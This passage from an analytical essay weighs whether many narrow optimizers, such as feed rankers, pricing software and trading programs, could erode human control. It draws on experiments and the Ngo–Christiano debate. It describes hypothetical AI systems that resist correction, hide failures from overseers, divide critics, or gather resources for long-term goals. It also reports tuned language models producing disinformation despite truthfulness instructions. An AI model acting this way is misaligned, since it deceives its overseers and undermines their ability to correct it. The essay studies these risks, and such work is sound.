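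Results also depend on which outcome a study measures. Gauthier and colleagues found changes in X users' views about particular events and policies but not in their party loyalty, so a study that measured only party loyalty would have missed the effect. People may have been loyal to a party for decades, while many would not have had a settled opinion about a recent criminal investigation.

One explanation for the difference between switching the algorithm on and switching it off is that people who got the algorithmic feed for the first time began to follow new accounts it showed them, particularly conservative activists. Of these people, 11.7% followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who kept the chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues found that, after the experiment, a chronological feed would have shown the people who had switched 60% more conservative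 posts than appeared in the feeds of people who never had.

Someone who has used the algorithm for years has probably already followed many such accounts. Turning the ranking off doesn't unfollow them, so the person's feed and opinions may change little. This could have hidden an effect in the Meta experiments, because almost all of the participants were existing users of Facebook or Instagram. If so, the finding that chronological feeds don't reduce polarization would show that the algorithm's influence is hard to reverse, rather than that it never existed.

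This resembles the accidental change in the three-step example, in which one random post on topic B permanently raised the user's interest in it. The experiment is evidence that a feed can have a lasting effect on users, but it didn't test whether X's software shows people activists because following them leads to more engagement later.

A simpler explanation is that people who used the chronological feed may have been unusual to begin with, since X shows the algorithmic feed by default and they had chosen the other one. They were slightly older, better educated and more interested in news. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for these differences and still found that switching the algorithmic feed on and switching it off had different effects. They acknowledge that traits they didn't measure, such as a desire for control, might explain part of the result.

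### Well-being

The ranking of a feed affects people's feelings while they are reading it. Milli and colleagues found that tweets from the engagement-based feed made people angrier, sadder and more anxious than tweets from the chronological feed, but also happier. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, people reported in short surveys inside the feed that they felt about 5 points less angry, on a 100-point scale, when they saw fewer hostile posts. These effects seem to fade quickly, because a survey after the experiment showed no significant difference in emotions between the groups.

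Longer experiments on ranking have not found effects on general well-being. Seven weeks with or without X's algorithm made no detectable difference to people's life satisfaction, and six months with Stray and colleagues' new rankings made no detectable difference to their mental health. People who left Facebook entirely, in the 2018 and 2020 deactivation experiments, did report feeling slightly better, but they knew they had left, and some may have expected to feel better.

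A feed that is better for politics may be less pleasant to use. Stray and colleagues combined participants' answers about their recent experiences on social media into an index. The index fell by 0.038 SD on average, and by more for people whose feeds contained extra news (0.068 SD) or posts that challenged political stereotypes (0.064 SD). Extra news was also one of the two changes that most reduced polarization. A company that optimized for user satisfaction instead of engagement might therefore decide against adding news, one of the more promising ways to reduce hostility between the parties.

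### Can experiments on individuals detect a slow change in society?

One reading of these results is that recommender systems have little effect on politics. Large, careful experiments found either no effect or changes of one or two points on a 100-point scale. Researchers who compared Meta's and X's ranking with chronological order detected no effect on affective polarization. Polarization in the United States has been growing for about four decades, so much of the increase came before algorithmic feeds existed.

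There is also little sign that the effects build up in individuals. The effect that Stray and colleagues measured over six months was no larger than the one Piccardi and colleagues measured after a week. If each week with a less hostile feed made people 2 degrees warmer toward the other party, the change over six months should have been enormous. The experiments changed feeds in different ways, so this comparison is far from conclusive, but it is consistent with people adjusting to a new feed and then staying about where they are.

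The other reading is that these experiments, like ordinary A/B tests, miss the effects that spread between people, and that those effects matter most. The participants still live among millions of people whose feeds haven't changed. Suppose that feeds make everyone 1 degree colder toward the other party through what they see on their own screens, and another 4 degrees colder through the news, conversations with friends, and politicians who have adapted to what spreads online. An experiment that fixed a thousand people's feeds would find an effect of 1 degree, even though fixing the whole country's feeds would eventually produce an effect of 5.

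The experiment in this example correctly measures the effect of a person's own feed. But the result would be the same 1 degree if the wider effect were zero, or if it ran in the opposite direction and canceled the direct effect. Critics who say the experiments miss a large harm therefore still need separate evidence for it. Stray and colleagues give one reason to expect the wider effect to add to the direct one, which is that less polarized people like and share posts that are less polarizing.

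The chronological feed is also an imperfect stand-in for life without algorithms. Milli and colleagues note that years of algorithmic recommendations have influenced which accounts people follow and what those accounts post. Both groups in an experiment share this history, so comparing them can't measure its effects. Nyhan and colleagues found no difference between newer and longer-standing Facebook users, which is some evidence against a large buildup of effects in individuals. It is much weaker evidence about society as a whole, because newer users have the same politicians and newspapers as longer-standing ones.

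The experiments are strong evidence against the claim that recommender systems rapidly turn ordinary people into extremists. They are weaker evidence against a slow effect on a whole society, and the experiment on X's feed found that ranking can change opinions and that some effects remain after people switch it off. But a public that has become more polarized or more conservative has not necessarily lost control, because people can still vote, pass laws and change the feed. None of these experiments measured whether recommender systems make people less able to do so.

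## Do many narrow optimizers push society in one direction or cancel out?

Each feed experiment tested a change to what individual users saw, but the loss-of-control scenario involves many systems acting at once. Ngo saw no good reason to think that millions of optimizers with simple goals would push society in one direction, and expected them mostly to cancel each other out. For example, a betting app tuned to raise stakes and a budgeting app tuned to raise savings push the same person's spending in opposite directions.

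Christiano replied that companies, governments and people pursue a mix of goals, and that those pursuing easily measured goals succeed more often and so come to control more and more resources. He assumed only that AI would make measurable goals easier to pursue than other goals, not that competition would get fiercer.

Ngo answered that this holds only where success depends on people who look at metrics. A company that maximizes revenue growth is more likely to go bankrupt than one that maximizes sustainable growth, and the biggest technology companies have enough cash to ignore small gains. Christiano pointed out that profit, user numbers and long-term survival are measurable too, and that companies use short-term metrics as steps toward them.

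If Ngo is right, the effects of many optimizers should differ from market to market and add up to little. If Christiano is right, organizations with measurable goals should hold a growing share of money and influence, and whatever nobody measures should decline in many areas at once.

### A small shared push

The effects of narrow optimizers could partly cancel out and still push society in one direction. Suppose each of N systems pushes society by an amount with two parts. One part, c, is the same for every system. The other is the system's own, has a typical size of s, and is equally likely to point either way. The shared parts add up to N × c. The separate parts mostly cancel, so their sum is typically only about √N × s.

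| Number of systems | Shared parts (c = 0.01) | Separate parts (s = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | about 10 |
| 10,000 | 100 | about 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | about 1,000 |

If the push that all systems share is only a hundredth the size of each system's own push, the overall direction is mostly luck with a hundred systems, but the shared push determines it with a million. Ngo would still be right that most of the effort cancels out.

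In the model, all systems are equally large and independent, but real systems aren't. The model also doesn't establish whether real systems have a shared part. Markets where simple programs already interact can help answer that question.

### Pricing programs that learned not to compete

Two rival sellers earn more if both charge high prices, but each can usually gain by undercutting the other. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated such a market. Each firm used a Q-learning program that chose among 15 prices, remembered both firms' last prices, and maximized its own firm's profit over time. The programs could not communicate and started with no knowledge of the market.

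The researchers measured the result as a profit gain:

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A gain of 0% means ordinary competition, and 100% means that the firms together earn as much as a single monopoly would. The programs reached gains of 70% to 90% across a wide range of settings. In the main experiment, the gain was 85% with two firms, 64% with three and 56% with four.

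Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single round to find out why neither did so on its own. In a typical case, both programs had been charging 1.78. After the cut, the other program lowered its price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54, and prices took five to seven rounds to climb back. The price war made the cut unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

The programs learned this by trial and error. When a program tried a low price, it won customers for one round but lost more in later rounds, so it lowered its estimate of what a low price was worth. The other program's estimates changed in the same way. Each ended up close to the most profitable response to the other, although nobody had given either the goal of keeping both prices high.

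As in the three-step example with topics A and B, the result depends on the programs looking ahead. When they gave little weight to future profits, the gain fell to 16%, and most of that could come from the limited choice of prices. Programs with no memory of past prices, which can't punish a price cut, also came close to competing normally.

Researchers disagree about whether commercial software behaves like this. The simulated programs typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle into stable behavior, though *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that more advanced algorithms sometimes do so much faster. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that Q-learning programs don't collude if they keep experimenting enough, and that there is no evidence that Q-learning is widely used in pricing. *Algorithmic Pricing and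 Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reviews research in which collusion broke down when programs moved from their training environment to a market.

Small design choices can also decide the outcome. According to *Learning to Charge More* (2025), programs that learn only from the prices they charged can keep prices near the monopoly level, while programs that also work out what other prices would have earned compete normally. An engineer could choose between these designs without considering their effect on competition.

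### Petrol stations and apartment rents

The best evidence from a real market comes from Germany, where pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in 2017. Stations don't disclose whether they use it, so Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, inferred adoption when a station's pricing changed abruptly in several ways within a few weeks. They then used adoption across each station's brand to separate the software's effect from other differences between stations.

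*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2023), an article by two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov, summarizes the results. Adopting the software raised stations' margins by about 15% on average. Stations with no local competitor had no detectable increase. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software, in which case they rose by almost 40%.

If the software had only improved demand forecasts, stations without competitors should have gained too, so the pattern suggests that the software weakened competition. The timing also fits the simulations. An earlier version of the study, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021), found that margins began to rise about a year after both stations in a two-station market had adopted the software. The stations had also become more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately,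 but no more likely to match an increase.

This is still indirect evidence. Nobody outside the companies knows how the programs work, or whether rival stations bought the same one. Since 2013, partly because of worries about tacit collusion, Germany has required stations to report price changes in real time. The rule was meant to protect drivers, who can use the data to find cheap petrol, but it may also have helped the software, because a rival's program can use the data to detect a price cut at once.

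In the American rental market, the main accusation is that competing landlords shared both software and data. RealPage sells software that recommends rents. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), landlords supplied confidential data on applications, leases and occupancy, which RealPage used to train its models and to recommend rents to competing landlords. The software also had "guardrails" that tended to raise rents by overriding the models.

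RealPage's software made each recommendation for one landlord's apartments, so no part of it needed the goal of raising rents across a city. If fifty landlords estimate demand separately, some will guess too high and others too low, and the cheaper buildings will draw tenants away from the expensive ones. If all fifty use a model whose estimates are 5% too high, no landlord will undercut the rest. But the US Justice Department also alleged that RealPage and the landlords knew the software would align their prices. If so, this was partly an ordinary cartel that coordinated through software.

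The litigation has produced settlements rather than a ruling on who was right:

- **Federal government.** In November 2025, RealPage agreed to a proposed judgment that mostly bars it from using competitors' confidential data to calculate a rent. It may train models only on such data that is at least 12 months old and doesn't come from active leases. In July 2026, the Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) set similar limits for Willow Bridge, a large landlord.
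- **Renters.** In October 2026 a federal court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million, as Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. The companies that settled deny wrongdoing, according to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*.
- **States and the District of Columbia.** A group of states argues that the federal deal doesn't end their own claims, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. The District's case was due for trial in March 2027, but Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed* reports that a judge has canceled that date.

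These cases all rest on an alleged agreement. *Learning to Charge More* explains that American law generally permits high prices that companies reach without communicating, including prices set by programs that never exchange information. The conduct alleged against RealPage may therefore be illegal, while the result in Calvano and colleagues' simulation would probably be legal. Clark and Ershov suggest that regulators could test pricing software in simulated markets and flag programs that punish price cuts. *Learning to Charge More* warns that such a test would miss programs that reach high prices without punishing price cuts.

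### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

Pricing software may take a year to change a market. On May 6, 2010, trading programs helped to bring down American share prices within minutes. A joint report that year by two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed the afternoon:

- **2:32 p.m.** In an already nervous market, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which track the S&P 500 share index, for about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to make up 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.
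- **2:41 to 2:44.** High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, had bought some of these contracts and now began to sell them. The price fell by about 3%. All this trading raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster.
- **2:45:13 to 2:45:27.** High-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds, largely with one another, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. By then the E-mini had lost more than 5% since 2:41.
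- **2:45:28.** An automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to recover.
- **Until about 3:00.** The disruption had spread to individual shares, where many firms' programs had paused or withdrawn. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40, some at a penny and others at $100,000. Exchanges later canceled them.

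The fund's program used volume as a proxy for how much the market could absorb. Heavy trading usually means many buyers, but that afternoon much of the volume came from the same contracts passing back and forth. The program's sales helped create the volume that made it sell more, while the high-frequency programs were only limiting their own risk.

The fund's order only partly explains the crash. The exchange's operator disputed how much the order had contributed, and in 2016 a London trader, Navinder Sarao, pleaded guilty to manipulating the E-mini market, including on the day of the crash, by placing orders he meant to cancel.

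The SEC responded quickly, approving in June 2010 a five-minute pause for any S&P 500 share whose price moved by 10% within five minutes. A later system blocks trades outside a moving price band. Regulators also tightened the limits for halting the whole market, which now apply when the S&P 500 falls by 7%, 13% or 20% in a day. Market-wide halts occurred four times in March 2020. The safeguards can also cause problems. On August 24, 2015, nearly 1,300 separate halts made it hard to price funds that held the affected shares.

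Trading halts work because a crash is obvious, prices are public, and stopping for a few minutes does little harm. There is no equivalent of the 10% limit for a gradual rise in rents or change in political language.

### When people adapt to the proxy

A ranking system can influence people who produce content as well as those who read it. In January 2018, Facebook began to favor posts that drew comments and reshares, especially among friends and family, with the stated aim of encouraging "meaningful social interactions". In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on internal documents about the effects. Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, had complained to Facebook that divisive posts were doing best and that his staff felt pressure to produce bad content. One Polish political party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had led it to increase its share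 of negative posts from 50% to 80%.

These accounts come from people with an interest in blaming Facebook, and there was no comparison group. But the mechanism is plausible, and experiments on individual users miss wider effects like this one.

The Polish example also shows how optimizers that work against each other can still push society in one direction. Rival parties compete for the same voters, so their efforts may cancel out in the election results, but if all of them become more negative to win votes, politics becomes more negative overall.

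El and Zou (2025) tested a related effect with language models in *Moloch's Bargain*. They tuned two small models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts about news events. For each product, candidate or event, a model wrote competing messages, and 20 people simulated by another language model chose between them. One training method taught the model to imitate the winning messages, and the other also taught it to predict the audience's comments.

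The tuned models won more often, but in nine out of ten comparisons they also produced more harmful content, such as false claims or encouragement of unsafe behavior, even though they were instructed to stay truthful. With the second method, the share of Qwen's social media posts that contained disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. In one example, the source article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the tuned model wrote that 80 people had died. Llama's share on the same task fell from 7.78% to 5.53%, so competition for an audience doesn't always reduce truthfulness.

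Real people shared some of the simulated audience's taste. They preferred the tuned Llama's sales pitches to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. But the share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose only from 2.28% to 2.60%. Even if every additional misleading pitch had won, that would explain very little of the advantage. The false claims El and Zou detected were apparently more a by-product of the tuning than the reason it worked, which suggests that a company could filter them out and keep most of the advantage.

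In the election task, the tuned Llama won about 54.9% of its contests against the original. If both candidates used the tuned model, each would again win 50% of the time, but disinformation would appear in 6.41% of their statements instead of 5.08%. Neither could then return to the original model without losing votes.

These models, like the chatbots trained on approval, are general systems, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about narrow ones. But a feed that only ranks posts can still reward people or language models for inventing a death toll.

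### What decides whether the pushes add up?

Narrow optimizers can push society in one direction when they share a proxy. Facebook's ranking gave left-wing and right-wing parties the same reason to provoke comments. The experiment by Milli and colleagues fits this pattern, since Twitter's ranking made the political posts people saw much angrier. Systems with opposed goals can cancel out each other's progress toward those goals, while the side effects of the methods they share still add up.

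When companies share a model or dataset, separate errors that would have canceled out can turn into a common error, even if the companies have no wish to cooperate. The number of systems is then misleading, because a thousand landlords using one pricing model may behave more like a single landlord than like a thousand independent ones.

Competition for one resource can harm people or protect them. In the Production Web, a scenario in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, competitive pressure drives people out, and competition for attention seems to make political posts worse. Competition among petrol stations, though, protects drivers, who were harmed when software weakened it. The effect depends on whether competitors win by offering something people want, such as a lower price, or by doing something that only raises the proxy.

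The effects of narrow optimizers are more likely to cancel out where users can push back or where markets are separate. Users who compare prices or leave a tiresome platform make it harder to raise the proxy in ways that harm them. A pricing program in Hamburg has little effect on drivers in Munich. In Calvano and colleagues' simulation, the profit gain shrank as more firms entered. A regulator can oppose a shared push directly, but may be slow. New trading rules arrived within weeks of the flash crash, but the renters' settlements of 2026 cover leases going back to 2018.

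On this evidence, Ngo's objection is too strong within a single market, where simple programs can together produce a result that none of them was designed to produce. The objection is more convincing for society as a whole, because higher petrol prices, a five-minute market crash and angrier campaign posts are different problems, and nothing in these cases links them into a single trend.

Christiano's claim about growing resources also remains mostly untested. In German markets where only one of two petrol stations had the software, average margins didn't change, so the study provides no evidence that adopters were outcompeting their rivals. But it didn't measure how much petrol each station sold, and an adopter could have gained customers without earning more on each liter.

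## Could narrow systems resist correction without becoming general?

Even if thousands of narrow optimizers pushed society in one direction, people would still be in control as long as they could change the systems' targets or switch them off. A common view is that only general AI could prevent people from doing so. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* warns that narrow AI could help people develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, but counts loss of control among the risks that depend on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do.

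Ngo argued for this view in detail when he criticized Part I of Christiano's essay. Christiano replied that he had not meant narrow systems in particular, but Ngo's argument still applies to anyone who does.

### Ngo's dilemma

In Christiano's scenario, police software meant to reduce complaints ends up suppressing them and hiding the force's failures. Ngo doubted that a narrow system could do this. Suppose the software learns from past data that a longer complaint form makes more people give up. Complaints fall until a newspaper reports on the form, a university surveys residents about crime, and the city council holds a hearing. To keep complaints down, the software would now have to influence journalists, researchers and politicians, and plan months ahead. Old complaint records contain almost nothing that would teach it how. Ngo similarly asked how developers could train a system on whether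 a certain type of extortion would lead to an arrest a few months later.

In the AXRP podcast interview *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), Ngo said that breadth matters because of how systems handle different tasks. A system in a narrow domain can rely on memorized rules of thumb, but these are not enough when a task lasts for months, takes place in many different settings or comes with little data.

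Pushing a metric to an extreme against inventive opponents therefore takes reasoning about as general as theirs, so narrow systems would be too weak to cause the catastrophe. But Ngo argued that a system with such reasoning would not need a crude metric. People can learn a new job from a few examples and a vague description. If a general system could do the same, the city could ask it to make residents safer rather than to reduce complaints. If the system still learned the wrong goal and deceived the people who tried to correct it, the danger would be a misaligned general agent, which is the usual worry about AI, rather than a collection of narrow systems.

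Ngo recognized that manipulating people may be a narrow task, which would make it an exception to the first half of this argument. Developers can collect a lot of data on it, influencing one person depends little on the rest of the world, and the data stays useful because human psychology changes slowly. All of this is true of recommender systems. Ngo still didn't expect a catastrophe, because people learn what is addictive and find ways to avoid it, such as software that blocks websites. But he thought addictive AI could become a large public health problem.

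The pricing programs in the simulation by Calvano and colleagues kept prices high without any general ability, but their only opponents were similar programs, so they may not be another exception. A regulator can do something that no program has encountered in training, such as banning the software.

The second half of the argument is weaker. A general system may be able to pursue a vague goal, but its owner may prefer a crude one. X's ranking model, for example, comes from a general-purpose language model, but the company uses it to raise engagement. Even so, a ranking model with a bad target can't stop X from changing the target, so the obstacle to correction would be the company.

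### Cheap feedback and costly feedback

Ngo was also optimistic because people can use much better evidence to decide whether to keep a system in use than they can to train it. Training takes an enormous number of scores, so each one has to be cheap. A participant in the discussion suggested that the better evidence could cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much per evaluation, and Ngo imagined whole academic disciplines studying the effects of the most powerful systems for years. A system that had never trained on this evidence would have had no practice at making it look good.

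Slow feedback can expose a bad proxy, as it did with police statistics. Many US police departments track crime and police activity with a system called CompStat, which influences officers' promotions and pay. According to Clarke, reported crime in New York City was down 80% one year, but officers said in interviews that the real fall was only about 40%. Interviews are too slow for running a police department day to day, but they revealed that officers were underreporting crime.

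Expensive feedback is also more trustworthy because people use it less often. Suppose a city judges police software by a yearly survey of residents. Scores for different systems follow a bell curve, and half of the variance is random error. If the city picks the best of 10 systems, the winner's score will be about 0.8 standard deviations higher than its real quality, on average. If the city could test a million systems, the gap would be about 2.4 standard deviations.

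Christiano expected the two kinds of feedback to be more alike. Developers want systems that do well after release, so they will look for training methods that produce such systems. He thought they could realistically collect 10,000 historical examples of one-year plans, for instance. A system that had learned to handle tasks lasting anywhere from a second to a month would have handled some tasks more than two million times as long as others, and a two-year task is only 24 times as long as a one-month task. By contrast, what people really want is not just a longer version of something they already measure. Ngo answered that selection over such long periods is very weak, because a one-year trial takes a year. Most human progress comes from deliberate design and from trials that last days or weeks.

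In recommender systems, the distinction between the metric a model optimizes and the metric used to check it is already blurred. An A/B test should be a more expensive check on a ranking model trained on clicks, but after hundreds of tests the company has optimized the test metric too. Surveys and independent experiments are better checks because companies rarely use them to choose between models, but they only help if somebody acts on the results.

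### Do Christiano's replies rescue the narrow version?

Ngo also doubted that a system trained on short tasks would pursue the same metric over long periods. Reducing reported crime over the next ten minutes has little to do with reducing it over ten years.

Christiano replied that people choose systems by trial and error, but the systems may understand what they are doing and extend it. A system that can plan only 100 days ahead could still pursue a goal 10,000 days away. It could spend most of that time acquiring money and other broadly useful resources, then use its ordinary planning for the last 99 days. It could also chain many short-term predictions into a long-term one. Developers would have good reason to encourage this, because useful tasks tend to involve preparing for the future, and a system that maximizes wealth over 100 minutes is almost useless outside fields like day trading.

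These replies make it more plausible that powerful AI will pursue measurable goals over long periods. But they no longer describe narrow systems, because a system that gathers money and influence now and decides later how to use them is close to a general agent. Christiano accepted that he was talking about agents if "agent" covers everything that can steer the future, and he agreed that "non-agentic" reasoning isn't concerning.

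By the end of the exchange, Ngo was much more sympathetic to Christiano's argument, because he now took it to be about systems that understand the world in detail. They still disagreed about what such systems would learn from human ratings. Ngo thought they would most naturally learn to follow instructions. Christiano thought they might learn to do whatever gets high ratings, and that people could not easily tell the difference, since both kinds of system would look good in tests. The question is important for general AI, but its answer would not make narrow systems any better at resisting correction.

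### Getting stuck without an opponent

A society could also fail to correct narrow systems that don't resist correction. Clarke lists five mechanisms that could cause lock-in: collective action problems, regulatory capture, ambiguity, dependency, and opposition by the AI systems themselves.

Collective action problems can keep a bad proxy in use even if everyone who uses it would like to give it up. Suppose two video companies would both prefer to make their feeds less addictive, but whichever changes first loses users to the other. Neither changes, although both would accept a law that applied to them equally. Ngo thought this pressure was weak in most of society. Police forces, for example, have no close competitors, and voters rarely examine laws in detail. But he named addictive news feeds as a plausible case of companies competing to do something harmful.

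People who profit from a proxy may use regulatory capture to block the law that would solve the problem. The software only has to be profitable, because people do the lobbying. Clarke's example is the $17 million Facebook spent lobbying the US government while regulators were trying to introduce new rules on user data and misinformation.

**Ambiguity.** The numbers a system optimizes will be improving, which is good evidence in its favor, while critics may have only a vague sense that something is wrong. The critics may also be mistaken. Clarke used biased crime-prediction software as an example of harm that persists because of short-term incentives. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that people might choose the software even after careful thought if it reduces crime and costs compared with an alternative that has human bias. Clarke accepted this, but added that using the software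 now could make worse systems harder to refuse later.

*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* describes a case with none of these obstacles. In the late 1940s, the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, an efficient way to solve a large class of optimization problems. He later used it to plan his own diet and told his wife to serve him whatever the computer chose. The first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts, he went back to a common-sense diet.

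Dantzig could easily give up on the computer's diet because the results were absurd, nobody profited from them, and he didn't need a rival's agreement to eat something else. He also still knew how to choose a meal without a computer.

**Dependency.** A society that relies on AI for long enough may lose that last advantage. Clarke compares AI to electricity. If researchers found that electricity would make the distant future worse, people would probably modify the grid or dispute the research, because switching off the electricity would cause chaos. AI could also leave people without the skills to replace it. If software did most of the work of doctors and lawyers, universities might close their medical and law schools to save money.

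But people can often change a system's target without giving up the system. The maker of the hospital software that used cost as a proxy for need tested a better target, and X's staff can edit a weight without switching off the feed. Dependency on an AI system therefore locks in a bad proxy only if the proxy is hard to separate from the system. That could happen if many other systems had come to rely on the proxy, or if nobody left understood the work well enough to suggest a better proxy.

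Clarke describes two forms of the opposition mechanism. In the milder form, the systems raise their proxy scores so successfully that people don't realize anything is wrong. This is an extreme case of ambiguity and doesn't require a system to oppose anyone. In the stronger form, a system prevents people from changing it because a change would lower its score.

How far a system could go in resisting correction depends on how general it is. Clarke imagines police software that minimizes the complaints received by the end of each day. It would have no reason to run an advertising campaign convincing the public that complaining is useless, because the campaign would take too long to work. It might still offer better protection to people who don't complain. A more general system could divide its critics, cut funding for research on better AI, or undermine the leaders of a movement against it.

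Only this stronger form requires AI agents. The other mechanisms work through people's ordinary incentives and mistakes, so they could apply to a ranking formula or a pricing program.

In a comment on Clarke's post, Shah wrote that dependency and opposition were his main reasons for expecting lock-in, and that the other three mechanisms were relevant but less important. If he is right, a world with only narrow systems lacks opposition, one of the two strongest mechanisms, and lock-in would have to come mainly from dependency. Clarke also assumes that AI does so much of the work that the economy no longer needs most people, and narrow systems might never do that much.

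### How selection can protect a system that has no plan

Narrow systems might be neither passive under correction nor actively opposed to it. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, notes that useful software tends to survive and that software which disrupts its own operation tends not to. He calls such tendencies "tropisms", the word for the way plants grow toward light. A large collection of systems can tend toward self-preservation even if no system in it has a will to survive.

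Short tests could produce something similar in a recommender system. Suppose a company uses feed B and wants to try feed A, which is calmer. People spend 30 minutes a day on whichever feed they are used to, but only 27 minutes a day for the first month after a switch. In a two-week A/B test, B gets 30 minutes and A gets 27, so the company keeps B. If it had started with A, the same test would have favored A.

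In this example, B survives an attempt to replace it even though it doesn't predict the company's plans or do anything to influence them. Such protection is weak because it depends on people continuing to use a poor test. A test that compared the feeds in the second month would show no difference, and the company could also accept a brief drop in its numbers.

### Has anything like this happened before?

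Clarke found historical examples of all five mechanisms, though no example includes every one.

| Mechanism | Climate change | The rise of farming | Colonization of New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective action | Power companies that gave up fossil fuels would have lost business to those that didn't | Farming communities grew larger and displaced foragers | Tribes with guns devastated tribes without them, so each had a reason to trade land for guns |
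| Regulatory capture | Five oil companies spent €251 million on lobbying the European Union in the 2010s | – | – |
| Ambiguity | Scientists reached a consensus on the human cause only in the 1990s | – | Trade made the Māori richer at first, and about 540 chiefs signed a treaty that they knew would bring more settlers |
| Dependency | – | Foraging could not feed the larger population, and people lost the skills for it | – |
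| Opposition | – | – | The British broke agreements, confiscated land and fought wars |

The colonization of New Zealand is the clearest case of people losing control of their future. In 1769 the Māori were the only people there, and about a century later the British had much of the power. Shah thought this was surprisingly close to how he would expect an AI failure to happen. But the British were general agents with their own aims, and they used force when trade no longer gave them what they wanted, so the example supports Christiano's version of the scenario better than the version with narrow systems.

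Climate change involved no such opponent, but it is a different kind of lock-in. Clarke points out that physical changes to the climate make the damage irreversible. People can still change how they produce energy and reduce future emissions.

Farming comes closest to the narrow version. Nobody planned it, and it may have made life worse for thousands of years, since larger settlements had more epidemics and farmers had harder physical work and less varied food, though researchers dispute some of the health evidence. Giving it up would have meant starvation. But human agents helped farming spread, because farmers displaced other people. And although societies could not stop farming, they could still change their crops, their laws and who owned the land.

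Clarke considers these precedents far from decisive. They make it plausible that people can put off solving a serious problem for a very long time, but none of them shows a society permanently unable to change a set of tools that lacked general ability and that no group of people was using against it.

Speed also matters. Clarke suggests that people might ignore a slow problem until it is too late and might not have time to respond to a fast one. Nobody could overlook the flash crash, whereas a gradual change in what people read would be easy to miss but would leave more time to respond.

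### Would the narrow stage last?

Dependency takes time to develop, so its extent would depend on how long narrow systems remain in charge. In another comment on Clarke's post, the researcher Vanessa Kosoy argued that people would soon build something more general. Systems that can make long-term plans for open-ended problems offer large economic, political and military gains. Each company or government has a reason to build one, even if the combined result is disastrous for everyone.

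Recommender systems provide some support for her argument, since companies such as YouTube and Kuaishou have moved toward longer-term measures. But this is evidence of pressure for longer horizons within one domain, not evidence that a company needs its video feed to be able to negotiate contracts or design buildings.

Drexler argues that people could have very advanced AI without general agents. In the future he calls Comprehensive AI Services, separate systems each provide a service, such as translating a document, designing a spacecraft or developing another AI system. Together they can do anything a general agent could do. Each task has a limited scope and an end. A translation program's task ends when it has translated the document, so avoiding replacement next year would not help it with that task.

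He also expects people to keep making the most important decisions. A missile defense system or a trading program may have to act faster than a person can, but long-term strategy is less urgent. US nuclear strategy allows for a very fast counterattack, yet people have revised the strategy itself over decades. An AI system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options and let a person choose.

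This is a good answer to the claim that competition will force leaders to hand over strategy, but it is less reassuring about changes that nobody treats as strategic. An editor at X who changes a reply weight makes a small product decision, and a thousand such decisions could alter public debate without anyone choosing the overall direction. Drexler warns that advanced services could please the people they harm, as addictive games already do, and that connected services might develop unintended agent-like behavior.

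A world of services would also make general agents easier to build, and he thinks somebody probably will build them unless others actively prevent it. Four years after the report, he wrote that language models had made general agents more directly accessible than people had thought.

Carl Shulman, a reader of Christiano's essay, gave a different reason for thinking the intermediate stage would be unstable. He expected people either to repair most of the damage with fairly well-aligned AI or to lose almost all control. He could also imagine a lasting mixture, in which AI takes over some countries before the others learn to keep their own AI under control.

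When Ngo raised a similar objection, Christiano answered that people might keep trying to build better-aligned AI and keep failing, either because the problem is very hard or because change is too fast to give them time. This answer is reasonable for general AI that rapidly transforms the economy. It is much weaker for narrow systems, because their targets are easier to change and slower progress would leave more time to change them.

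The narrow stage could also end without anyone building a general system. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, propose that general ability may first appear in a network of AI agents that each have limited skills. They call this "patchwork AGI". To produce a financial report, for example:

1. One agent receives the request and divides up the work.
2. A second agent searches for market news and company filings.
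3. A third extracts figures such as revenue and profit from the filings.
4. A fourth writes and runs code to analyze trends.
5. The first agent combines the results into a report that none of them could have produced alone.

Companies have a reason to build such networks because specialized agents can be cheaper than one that does everything. Shared communication standards make it easier to add new skills. A network might gain general ability slowly as it adds skills, or suddenly when somebody introduces better software for dividing up the work. It might not need a central coordinator if agents could find one another and buy help directly.

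The network could include people too. Tomašev and colleagues describe a weaker form of patchwork AGI in which AI agents set the objectives and hire people only for narrow tasks, such as physical work or specialist advice. Each agent and person would have a limited role, but people would no longer choose the network's direction.

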